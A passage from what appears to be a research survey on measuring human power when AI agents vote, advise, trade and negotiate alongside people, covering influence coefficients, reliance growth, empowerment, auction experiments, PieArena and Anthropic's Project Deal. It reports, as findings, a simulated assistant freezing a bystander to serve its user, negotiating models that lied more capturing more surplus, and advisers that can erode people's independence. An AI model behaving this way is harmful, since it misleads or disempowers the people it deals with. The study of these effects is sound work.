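Kling and colleagues also measured exercised power, by removing one voter's votes and checking whether the result changed. Powerful voters reversed the result in only about a third of the cases where they could have done so, because they often voted with the majority. A bloc of agents might likewise be able to decide most votes but seldom overrule the residents. An experiment that recorded only overrulings would miss power the agents had not yet used.

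Recounting ballots works when everyone votes once, at the same time. In a longer game, a changed choice affects what the other players do next, so the researcher has to save the state of the game, replace one player's choices and let the rest continue. What the replay measures depends on the replacement. Reversing an agent's votes shows how much the outcome depends on them, while replacing them with the votes a typical resident would have cast shows how much difference it makes to have an agent in that seat.

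Replays of language models need a control, because the same model can respond differently to the same situation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, replayed 30 games of Werewolf, in which players talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them. They saved each game at the start of every in-game day, then reworded one player's messages without changing the content. When they reran a day without rewording anything, 14.2% of the other players' votes still changed.

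Simpler wording raised that figure by 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.8. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed about 16% of the votes to the wording. The calculation for a player's influence should therefore be

influence = share of outcomes that change when the player's choices are replaced − share that change when nothing is replaced

All seven players in those games were language models. Researchers cannot return a person to an earlier state, because people remember what happened the first time. New participants could take over from the saved point, but each replay would need a different group, and differences between people would add noise. The parallel games of Qian and colleagues do not isolate one player's influence either, because models replaced all three players at once.

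Replacing votes one at a time can also miss influence that people have as a group. If all nine members approve a project, changing any one vote has no effect, so each member's measured influence is zero and the total wrongly suggests that nobody affected the decision. Replacing all the residents' votes at once would change the outcome, which shows that the project depended on them, while replacing all three agents' votes would not. The researcher should therefore test groups as well as individuals.

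### Estimating the influence of advice

Suppose nine residents now hold all nine seats and an agent advises them. The quantity to measure is the influence coefficient, the fraction of a person's choices that follow an adviser's message and that the person would otherwise have made alone.

The rate at which people agree with an agent's advice overstates the agent's influence, because people would sometimes have made the same choice without it. The researcher can solve this by having the agent recommend one of two projects, A or B, at random for each decision. If residents choose A 70% of the time when the agent recommends A and 30% of the time when it recommends B, switching the recommendation from B to A raises the share choosing A by 40 percentage points.

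Each choice must be one of four kinds. The resident would follow either recommendation, choose A regardless, choose B regardless, or do the opposite of what the agent says. Then

choices of A when A is advised = followers + always A = 70%

choices of A when B is advised = always A + opposers = 30%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the share of followers minus the share of opposers, which is 40%. If people never react against the advice, the influence coefficient is 0.4. The remaining choices don't depend on the advice, with 30% always A and 30% always B. Residents agreed with the agent 70% of the time, but 30 of those percentage points were coincidence.

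If 10% of choices went against the advice, 50% would have to follow it to produce the same figures, so the estimate is a minimum when some people go against the advice. It is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 independent choices under each recommendation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.53, and it would be wider if many choices came from the same committee.

An adviser with a modest influence on each individual can have a large influence on a group. If all nine residents hear the same recommendation and respond independently in the proportions above, the committee chooses A 90% of the time when the agent recommends A and 10% of the time when it recommends B. The committee's coefficient is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for each resident, because the shared advice shifts all their votes in the same direction. The effect is smaller when residents already have a strong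 preference. If each would choose A 90% of the time without advice, the committee's coefficient would be about 0.4.

The two projects should be close in merit, because randomly recommending an obviously bad one would teach residents to ignore the agent and could cost them money.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a similar design with questions that had right answers. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

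The difference between right and wrong advice is 40 points, as in the committee example, but not all of it reflects uncritical following. Someone might check the reasoning behind a correct answer and accept it, then reject a wrong answer but make a mistake of their own. They would add to the gap despite having evaluated the advice both times. The 15-point fall is better evidence of harmful reliance, because the chatbot's errors made people do worse than they would have alone. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not remove the effect of wrong advice.

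Advice can also affect whether people decide at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could see AI advice that was usually wrong. Access to it nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. When accuracy carried no reward, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. An experiment that only compares two recommendations would not reveal this effect if both discouraged abstaining equally, so it also needs a group that gets no advice.

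Another method is to record each person's choice before and after the advice. Zhu and colleagues did this in a version of their game where a coach commented on moves that players had already planned. After the comments, 30.5% of users changed their offers. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their original decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

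This seems to show that the coach had very little influence over those decisions. But committing to an answer first may make people reluctant to change it. The players also had only 60 seconds for each offer, and the model took about 10.5 seconds on average to respond. A faster coach might have had more influence with the same comments.

### A model of growing reliance

An influence coefficient measured on the first day may be too low a month later. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose reliance on an adviser grows with use. If e is the influence coefficient now, its value after another round is

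e′ = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here h is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − e slows growth as less of the person's behaviour remains independent. Oberman's example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone.

With d = 0.05 and h = 0.2, a person who starts at zero reaches 0.20 after one round, 0.35 after two and 0.46 after three. The coefficient approaches h/(h + d) = 0.80, and the gap to that limit shrinks by a quarter each round. Reliance fades more slowly than it grows. If the messages stopped building it when e was 0.80, it would take 14 rounds to fall below 0.40.

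Oberman defines human power as the value a person can guarantee no matter what the adviser says. To calculate it, one finds the worst messages the adviser could send against each plan the person might adopt, regardless of the adviser's intentions, then picks the plan with the best worst case.

Suppose a resident chooses every week between a useful project worth 1 and a useless one worth 0, and would always choose the useful one without the adviser. If e is 0.4 and the adviser always recommends the useless project, the resident gets 0.6 a week on average. If the adviser always recommends the useful one, the resident gets 1. The guaranteed value is 0.6 in both cases, because the resident could not fully resist if the adviser started recommending the useless project. Good results therefore don't show that a person has kept their power. Oberman connects this with the republican idea of freedom,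 associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does.

Oberman proves that a higher e never increases what the person can guarantee, if the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done alone. If each round is worth between 0 and 1, and each later round counts for γ times as much as the one before, the loss is at most e/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, the most anyone can obtain is 10, and an influence coefficient of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 5. A small influence can cause such a large loss because one bad choice may leave the person worse off in every later round. In the weekly example, where choices have no lasting effects, the loss is much smaller.

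Oberman's model leaves out some common responses to advice. The person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it, but a driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model also uses one number for all kinds of reliance, though someone may trust an assistant's directions and ignore its advice on money. The person's goals and what they would achieve alone stay fixed, so the model does not include loss of skill through disuse. Reliance grows at a rate that depends on the messages but not on whether the advice was good.

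These are mathematical results, and Oberman did not fit the model to human behaviour. An experiment could do so by randomising recommendations throughout a long series of decisions and estimating e separately for the early, middle and late rounds. In the bargaining game, Zhu and colleagues found that players kept using the assistant about as often for offers but less and less for replies, which hints that reliance need not grow. However, they measured use of the assistant, not its influence, and each game lasted only nine turns.

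### Empowerment and bystanders

Votes and recommendations are easy to list, but many actions in a shared environment are neither. Empowerment is a more general measure of how much an actor's actions affect future states. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as

empowerment = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps | current state)

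where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a person is equally likely to move in any of four directions. If each leads to a different place, knowing the move removes all uncertainty about where the person ends up, and empowerment is 2 bits. If a locked door and three walls keep the person in the same place whatever they try, it is 0.

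The measure also applies to votes. On the nine-seat committee with independent, evenly divided voters, one resident's vote provides about 0.055 bits of information about the outcome. When the three agents vote as a bloc, that falls to 0.018 bits.

Empowerment does not depend on a person's goals, which helps when those goals are unknown. But a person who gains many trivial options can score higher than one who can secure the single outcome they care about. This version also uses the actions people take, so someone with a fixed habit would score zero even if they could have changed the outcome by acting differently.

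Yang and colleagues used empowerment to study a bystander, someone who shares an environment with an assistant that serves another person. In a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes, a user and a bystander each try to reach a goal, which moves when they get there. The researchers trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. Neither objective took the bystander into account.

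The user and the bystander were both simulated. They were path-planning programs, and no people took part.

The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random:

| What the assistant could do | Disempowered when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Disempowered when the assistant inferred the user's goal |
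|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander, which may explain the fall from 56% to 31%. The ability to freeze the bystander did harm mainly when the assistant pursued the user's inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it.

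The percentages show how often a bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with a random assistant, not how much less. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, but the trained one left it there because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. The study's definition counts this as disempowerment, even though the bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

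Giving the bystander's empowerment equal weight in the assistant's objective reduced the problem. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

The simulated bystanders never learned to avoid the assistant or acted against it in any other way, but people might. In the commuting game, people moved to the road that the agents left empty. If the assistant kept blocking someone's way, that person could look for another route, complain to the user or switch the assistant off.

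## Measuring the human share of resources in markets and negotiations

Markets and negotiations are easier to score than a grid of movable boxes because every participant finishes with a sum of money. That sum means little unless it is compared with the most the participant could have expected to earn. Earning $40 is a good result if that maximum was $45 and a poor one if it was $100. The agents may also have changed how much money there was to earn.

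### Gains from trade and the surplus share

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2.00 for an item and a seller would accept as little as $1.50. If they trade at $1.80, the buyer gains $0.20 and the seller gains $0.30. Their total gains from trade, also called the surplus, are $0.50 at any price they agree on, and the price determines only how they split it. In a laboratory market, the experimenter privately gives each trader their own limit, and so can calculate how much each side gained from every trade.

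With more traders, the surplus also depends on who trades with whom. Suppose three buyers would pay up to $10, $8 and $6, and three sellers have costs of $3, $5 and $7. At a price of $6.50, only the first two buyers and the first two sellers want to trade. The buyers gain $3.50 + $1.50 = $5, and so do the sellers, so the total surplus is $10. If the $10 buyer instead bought from the $7 seller, the $8 buyer from the $5 seller and the $6 buyer from the $3 seller, there would be three trades, but the surplus would be only $9.

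The largest possible total is the theoretical surplus, here $10. Market efficiency is the fraction of it that the traders actually realise, so the market with three trades is 90% efficient. The equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many items as sellers offer, is the price p that minimises

sum over buyers of max(0, limit − p) + sum over sellers of max(0, p − cost)

At any other price, the sum is too large because it includes profits on trades with no willing partner. *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) prints this expression with a maximum instead of a minimum, which would select an extreme price. In the example, any price from $6 to $7 minimises the sum, and $6.50 is the midpoint. The researcher should decide in advance which price in such a range to use, because the choice affects how much each seat could earn.

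The human share of the surplus then takes four steps to measure:

1. Calculate what each seat would earn if everyone traded at the equilibrium price.
2. Run the market and record what each seat earned.
3. Add up the earnings of people and of agents, and divide each total by what those seats could have earned and by the realised surplus.
4. Compare the people's results with those of the same seats in an all-human market.

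A hypothetical market has twelve seats, each of which could earn 10 at equilibrium, so the theoretical surplus is 120. People fill every seat in the baseline, and agents replace six of those people in the mixed market.

| | All-human market | Mixed market |
|---|---|---|
| Realised surplus | 90 | 116 |
| Market efficiency | 75% | 97% |
| Earned by the six seats that people hold in both markets | 45 | 49 |
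| Earned by the other six seats | 45 (people) | 67 (agents) |
| Surplus share of the first six seats | 50% | 42% |
| Parity ratio of the first six seats | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The people in the first six seats earn more than before, but their share falls from 50% to 42%. If they had kept half of the larger total, they would have earned 58. Market growth therefore raised their earnings by 13 and the smaller share reduced them by 9, leaving a gain of 4. Studies need to report both earnings and shares, because earnings alone would suggest that agents helped these people and shares alone would suggest harm. Reporting both is especially important because unequal returns can compound when traders reinvest them.

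The agents earned 67 from seats worth 60 at equilibrium, or 112% of their potential, while the people earned 82% of theirs. Traders can exceed 100% by buying below the equilibrium price or selling above it, at the expense of the other party. Some of the people's missing 18% went to the agents, and some was lost because worthwhile trades did not happen.

Some seats can often earn more than others, and the parity ratio then needs to be divided by the share people could have earned instead of their share of seats. If the people had received worse limits and could have earned only 48 of the 120 at equilibrium, their fair benchmark would be 40% instead of 50%, and a share of 42% would give a ratio of 1.05. An experimenter can avoid this correction by giving each person and a matching agent identical limits.

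### The first auctions with people and software

The method predates language-model agents. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which students received private price limits and called out offers to buy or sell. This arrangement is called a continuous double auction. Anyone can name or accept a price at any time, and most large financial exchanges use it. Smith found that a handful of inexperienced traders soon reached prices close to equilibrium.

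High efficiency is weak evidence that traders are skilled. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) describes a 1993 experiment in which programs that named random prices, limited only by a rule against making a loss, were about as efficient as people. Later work showed that random traders reach equilibrium prices only under some patterns of supply and demand. Even so, a mixed market can be 97% efficient without anyone in it trading well, which is another reason to record what each trader earned.

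*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001), a study at IBM, put people and software bidders into the same auction for the first time, with six of each. The agents in this and the other auction experiments of the period were programs with explicit pricing rules, not language models. One of IBM's two strategies, ZIP, raised its profit margin when recent trades suggested that it could get a better price and lowered it when it risked not trading. The other, GD, used recent offers to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted, then chose the price with the highest expected profit.

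The agents consistently gained significantly more than the people. This surprised the IBM team, because all-human and all-agent markets had both come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed far from equilibrium. A later summary by other researchers says the prices converged, which contradicts IBM's own abstract. The human baseline came from only one session of twelve people.

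Grossklags and Schmidt (2006), in *Software Agents and Market (In)Efficiency*, asked whether it matters if people know that a software agent is in the market. They ran 18 sessions with 108 students in Jena, Germany. In each session, six students traded contracts in five imaginary firms. A bank would always buy or sell a bundle of one contract in each firm for 100 units of experimental money. In 12 of the sessions, a software agent made riskless profits when the five contracts together could be bought on the market for less than 100 or sold there for more. In half of those sessions, the students knew that an agent was present.

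The researchers scored prices by how close they came to the contracts' true values, with 1 as a perfect score. This is different from measuring efficiency as realised surplus. The average score was 0.82 without the agent, 0.75 with an undisclosed agent and 0.81 with a disclosed one. The evidence that the undisclosed agent made prices less accurate than in the all-human market is fairly weak, since the difference in the main comparison was significant only at the 10% level. Disclosure had a clearer effect, but the experiment does not show why. People did not withdraw from the market when they knew about the agent.

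The agent began with 100,000 units, like everyone else, and made an average profit of about 0.3%. Because the market was zero-sum, this profit came from the six people, who lost about 0.05% each. The human share of final wealth was therefore almost equal to the human share of seats. Yet if the price result is real, one hidden agent made prices less accurate for everybody, which means a trader can affect a market without ending up with much of its money.

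De Luca and Cliff returned to IBM's design in 2011. In each of nine sessions, three human buyers and three human sellers traded with agents that had the same roles and limits. Each session had ten three-minute rounds, and each trader received 13 units to buy or sell at the start of every round. Every participant got £20, and the two best human traders got bonuses of £40 and £20.

Three sessions used ZIP. Three used GDX, a descendant of GD that also considered whether to wait for a better trade later. The last three used AA, short for Adaptive Aggressive, which estimated the equilibrium price and adjusted how much profit to give up for a better chance of trading. Because people and agents had matching limits, their efficiencies can be converted into approximate shares of the surplus:

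| Agents' strategy | Agents' earnings, as % of potential | People's earnings, as % of potential | People's surplus share (calculated) | Trades between a person and an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 101% | 94% | 48% | 30% |
| GDX | 104% | 87% | 45% | 42% |
| AA | 108% | 87% | 45% | 32% |

De Luca and Cliff report that the difference in profit between agents and people was 9% when the agents used ZIP, 23% with GDX and 27% with AA. The strategy seems to affect the difference, although each was tested in only three sessions. Every session with people also included agents, so the experiment shows that people earned less than the agents, but not whether they earned less than they would have if they had traded only with each other.

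The advantage of being a buyer or a seller varied from session to session. In eight of the nine sessions, at least five of the six most efficient traders were on the same side of the market. De Luca and Cliff suspect that people's early expectations about prices caused this, because they did not see the pattern in all-agent markets. People and agents were split evenly between the two sides, so the advantage could not favour either group as a whole. If all the people had been sellers, their share might have reflected the disadvantage of being a seller.

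The table's last column gives the share of trades that were between a person and an agent. This share would have been 50% if buyers and sellers had paired up at random, but it ranged from 30% to 42%. De Luca and Cliff fairly describe the people as well integrated into the market, although both groups traded among themselves more than chance would predict.

### Separating speed from strategy

An agent that wins because it reacts first has a different kind of advantage from one that sets better prices. IBM had slowed its agents by making them pause between actions, usually for one second and sometimes for five. De Luca and Cliff ended their paper by proposing to test agents limited to human reaction times.

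Their group first changed how traders received their orders. In the older experiments, everyone got a full set at the start of each round, which rewarded whoever could grab the best trades in the first few seconds. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), a review for the UK government, reports new sessions in which orders arrived gradually, as they do in real markets. In these sessions, the agents no longer clearly outperformed people. The same researchers later made the stronger claim that people had outperformed both AA and ZIP. They also tried slower agents, but had too few sessions to draw a conclusion.

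In a fuller test, *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues (2012) kept the AA strategy and the gradual supply of orders, and changed only how often the agents woke to act. The agents woke every 0.1 seconds in three sessions, faster than any person could respond, and every 10 seconds in the other four. Each 20-minute session had six people and six agents with equal potential earnings, for a total of 42 people.

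| Agents woke every | Agents' earnings, as % of potential | People's earnings, as % of potential | Market efficiency | People's surplus share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 96.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% | 48% |
| 10 seconds | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 50% |

People did better in every session with slow agents than in any session with fast ones. With seven sessions split three and four between the two speeds, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 35, or about 2.9%, which is the lowest p-value the experiment could have produced.

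The agents' earnings did not differ detectably between the two versions. When the agents were fast, people lost 5.7 percentage points of their potential and the agents gained only 0.9, so most of the money that people lost went to nobody. The human share can fall when agents enlarge the total and take more of it, as in the invented market above, or when fast agents shrink the total and people bear nearly all of the loss, as happened here.

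Fast agents also made people's results more uneven. Profit dispersion is the square root of the average squared difference between traders' actual profits and what they would earn at equilibrium. Among people it was 164 with slow agents and 236 with fast ones, while among agents it was about 100 in both cases. Cartlidge and colleagues suggest that people could take slow agents' offers into account but found fast agents' offers confusing or never noticed them. The experiment did not test either explanation.

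These results do not show how much of the agents' original lead came from speed and how much from strategy. In markets with AA agents, people received about 45% of the surplus when all the orders arrived at once, and 48% when the agents acted ten times a second but orders arrived gradually. The way orders arrived may therefore have mattered at least as much as the agents' speed, but the two studies also differed in their participants and in how often the equilibrium price changed. A clean test would independently vary strategy, speed and the way orders arrive in one experiment.

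In later work with the same trading platform, Cartlidge and Cliff found that very fast agents could split a market into people and agents, with a significantly higher proportion of trades taking place within each group. The surplus share might not reveal this split. If six people trade only with each other and six agents do the same, people may still earn half the surplus while having no effect on the agents' trades.

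### Bargaining against language-model agents

Researchers have published very few figures for how people and language-model agents divide a surplus when they trade or bargain with each other. Many studies whose titles suggest such a measurement have a different design. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, language models were the only traders in a replication of Smith's auctions. Qian and colleagues had people and models bargain over chips in separate groups. In Project Deal, the agents traded on behalf of people.

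The most direct evidence comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which business students at an elite American university negotiated with GPT-5. (This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who studied assistants in the chip-trading game.) The two sides exchanged written messages for up to six rounds. Each side's private instructions determined what every possible agreement was worth to it and what it would get by walking away.

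In a negotiation, the value of walking away takes the place of a trader's limit price. For any agreement,

a party's surplus = value of the agreement to that party − value of walking away

a party's surplus share = that party's surplus ÷ total surplus of both parties

If a seller could get $500,000 for a building from another buyer, and this buyer would walk away rather than pay more than $600,000, they have $100,000 to divide. A price of $540,000 gives the seller 40% of it.

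In the first experiment, students sold a property to a GPT-5 agent, and price was the only issue. In 68 sessions chosen to balance the versions of the agent and who spoke first, students captured 39.7% of the surplus and the agent captured 60.3%. With one person and one agent, parity is 50%, so the parity ratio was 0.79. Some students faced plain GPT-5, and others faced a version with extra software that tracked the negotiation and planned its tactics. Both versions captured significantly more than the students, and the extra software made no significant difference.

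In the second experiment, students and the agent negotiated a job offer with several terms, such as salary and starting date. They could enlarge the surplus by each giving way on the terms that mattered less to them. In 40 balanced sessions, students captured 53.8% of the surplus and the agent 46.2%, a parity ratio of 1.08 for the students. The difference from an even split was not statistically significant.

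| | Property price | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Sessions that ended in agreement | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Students' surplus share (balanced sessions) | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| Students' role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| Immediate preparation | None specific to the task | Coaching on deals with several issues |

The two negotiations differed in more than complexity, so they don't establish that GPT-5 is better than people at haggling but no better at complex deals. The students were always sellers in the price negotiation, which could explain some of the gap. Sellers in this scenario might also get about 40% from human buyers. The job negotiation assigned roles at random, but its students had just been coached for that kind of negotiation and did it as a take-home assignment instead of in class. Any of these differences could have contributed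 to the students' better result in the job negotiation.

Neither task had an all-human baseline. Zhu, Cui and colleagues did have 23 pairs of students negotiate with each other, but over a different job offer. These pairs realised 87% of the largest possible surplus on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents given the same task realised 96%.

Those two figures show why the baseline would be useful. Suppose a person negotiating with GPT-5 also reached deals worth 96% of the maximum. A 46% share of such a deal would be worth slightly more than half of a typical deal between two students, so the person would do better than with a human partner despite getting the smaller share. Checking whether this happened would require both all-human and mixed negotiations over the same job.

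Researchers should report agreement rates alongside shares because a failed negotiation has no surplus to divide. If people receive 39.7% of the surplus in the 92% of sessions that reach a deal, they receive roughly 37% of the surplus available across all sessions. The agent gets about 55%, and the remaining 8% is lost. If an agent demanded 80% and half of its partners walked away, it would average 40% of the available surplus, but researchers who counted only completed deals would record its share as 80%.

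The students had finished a course in negotiation, so people without that training might do worse. GPT-5 is also no longer among the strongest models. How an agent wins its share could also affect how the figures are interpreted. When the researchers had 13 models negotiate with one another, a model that lied more often than its opponent tended to capture slightly more of the surplus, and models often lied more when price was the only issue. The researchers did not show that lying explained GPT-5's advantage over students.

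An agent's manner is also part of the treatment. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance on separate scales and testing many combinations, which human negotiators could not reliably act out. A study that used one prompt would then cover only one of these combinations. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to an agent as they would to a person, and suggest holding the agent's persona constant while varying who it negotiates with.

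In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants play the same three-stage game of offers and counteroffers in real time against either another person or a GPT-based agent. PieArena lacks this comparison. In a further condition, the agent's earnings may affect another participant. Comparing the three conditions can help separate reluctance to give money to a machine from a change in how people bargain.

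The gap in the evidence is even wider for auctions with many traders. The software in the older experiments was built for double auctions and acted within a fraction of a second or a few seconds. Language models can talk, follow unusual instructions and change their approach, but they may be slower. The size of the people's disadvantage in 2011 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if language models replaced that software.

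### Markets that predict whether research will replicate

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a scientific finding holds up in a new study, a price of $0.70 suggests that traders put the chance at about 70%. Researchers can measure how much money people make in such a market and how far they move the price.

In *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2023) let 33 graduate students trade with software agents on whether 12 published findings would replicate. The agents, which were not language models, had learned from the results of about 400 earlier replications and expert evaluations, and they traded only when a paper resembled those in their training data. The final price differed from the true outcome (1 if the finding replicated,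 0 if it did not) by an average of 0.497 in the mixed markets and 0.552 in agent-only markets, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The students also affected the agents' behaviour. When only agents could trade, five of the 12 markets had no trades. In four of those five, agents began trading once the students were present. Counting only the students' own trades would miss this influence, because some of the agents' trades would not have happened without the students.

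The larger experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* recruited 97 researchers from six fields and covered 30 findings. Each person had $25 to invest in a market and each agent had $500, as much as 20 people. The experimenters gave each agent this much so it would not run out of money during a 12-hour market. To balance the influence of people and agents, they then tuned how many agents could trade at once and how strongly each trade moved the price.

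This is sensible if the goal is a good forecast, but it complicates measuring human influence because the experimenters set part of the human share. A seat share based on head counts would leave out the difference in cash, and one based on cash would leave out the limits on how often agents could trade. Measuring influence would require running the market at several settings and reporting how the result changed.

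In the three fields that had only mixed and agent-only markets, 42 of 101 human participants made a profit in the market that determined their pay. This count does not give the human share of the profits, because a few large wins could outweigh many small losses. Calculating that share would require the starting and final balances of every person and agent.

The other three fields also had human-only markets, which allows a comparison of prices for 15 findings. If the price in a mixed market falls between the price people reach alone and the price agents reach alone, its position might show how much weight people had. This seems to work for one psychology finding, which agents alone priced at 0.71, people alone at 0.17 and the mixed market at 0.57. That would give people about a quarter of the weight.

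But in eight of the 15 cases, the mixed market's price was outside the range between the human-only and agent-only prices. For one sociology finding, the price settled at 0.23 with people alone and 0.62 with agents alone, but reached 0.77 in the mixed market. Traders respond to the price as well as set it, and some participants said that they followed trends. Prices from the separate markets therefore can't be used to work out how much weight people had in the mixed one, just as results from separate groups couldn't be used to predict traffic in the commuting game.

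A mixed market's accuracy also doesn't show how much people influenced its prices. In sociology, mixed markets had the smallest average error, at 0.42, compared with 0.47 for agents alone and 0.54 for people alone. In psychology, people alone did best at 0.38, while the mixed and agent-only markets both had errors of about 0.53. Those similar errors don't establish that agents controlled the mixed psychology markets, because the two kinds of market could still price the same finding differently. Agents alone priced one of the five findings at 0.64, while the mixed market priced it at 0.39, close to the 0.41 from people alone.

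### Position and persuasion in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they do not have to keep their promises. A player can gain territory through good tactics or by persuading others to help.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model that wrote messages with a separate planning system that chose moves. It played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, while its opponents averaged 12.4% each. The six human players in a typical game held 86% of the seats and won about 74% of the points, for a parity ratio of 0.87.

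Much of Cicero's success came from choosing good moves rather than from talking people into giving up territory. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) examined about two dozen new games between people and Cicero. Cicero again tended to outplay its human opponents, but its communication was weaker than its tactics, and it had particular difficulty with deception and persuasion.

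The final board shows how much territory people lost, but not whether an agent's messages changed their moves. To measure persuasion separately, as an influence coefficient, a researcher could compare the moves players intend before each conversation with those they make afterwards, using rounds without messages from the agent as a control. An agent could win much of the board with a coefficient near zero, or lose despite persuading many people.

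## Measuring how well people are represented when agents trade for them

Cicero played to win for itself, whereas a shopping or selling agent usually acts for someone else, who keeps whatever it wins. If every buyer and seller sends an agent, people's share of actions is zero because they make none of the offers, and their share of resources is 100% because they own everything that is traded. Both figures would be the same whether the agents served people well or badly.

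Suppose a resident who cares most about the playground can't attend the budget committee and sends a delegate. The delegate might act as though she preferred the library, or might understand her wishes but bargain badly. She might never find out, because she sees only the final list of projects. A study of delegation therefore has to compare the agent's choices with the person's preferences and check whether the person can recognise a poor result.

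A slightly worse deal can still be worth having if it saves effort. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, describes people as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Someone who loses $2 on a sale but avoids an hour of haggling may be content.

### Preference fidelity

Preference fidelity is how closely the preferences an agent acts on match those of the person it acts for. The simplest test is to have both rank the same options and count how many pairs they put in the same order. *Project Swap* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did this with books. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. They chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, then sent a Claude agent onto an open trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. The participants also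 ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

Ten books make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. An agent that guessed would get 22.5 of them right on average, and 61% is about 27.5, so the chat was worth roughly five extra pairs. Statisticians often put the same result on a scale called Kendall's tau:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order = 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22

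Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and guessing averages 0. Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair. Still, given a random pair of these books, an agent would pick the wrong one 39% of the time.

A random ranking of ten books gets at least 28 of the 45 pairs right about one time in five, so one person's score means very little, and only an average over many people can show that agents have learned anything.

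Guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. If nearly everyone would rather read a prizewinning novel than an accounting manual, an agent can beat 50% without any information about the person it represents. Comparing each agent's ranking with a different participant's would show how much of the 11-point gain comes from general popularity. The target should also account for the fact that people don't rank books identically when asked twice. If they agreed with their own earlier rankings on 85% of pairs, for example, 85% would be a more sensible target than 100%.

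Fidelity and bargaining skill can fail separately, so it helps to divide a person's shortfall into two parts, with every book valued by the person who will read it:

shortfall = (best book available − book the agent aimed for) + (book the agent aimed for − book it brought home)

Suppose a reader values the best book she could have had at 10. Her agent aims for one she values at 6 and comes back with one she values at 5. She lost 4 because the agent misunderstood what she wanted and 1 in the trading, so a much better negotiator could have recovered only the 1. Anthropic found a similar pattern in the book market. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

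In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the experiment before the book swap, an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent was missing the fact that he already had one.

### The same people and goods in four markets

Project Deal was a market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions.

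For a week in December 2025, the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat service. Software chose at random which agent could act next. The agents never checked with the people they represented, and nobody could step in or veto a deal.

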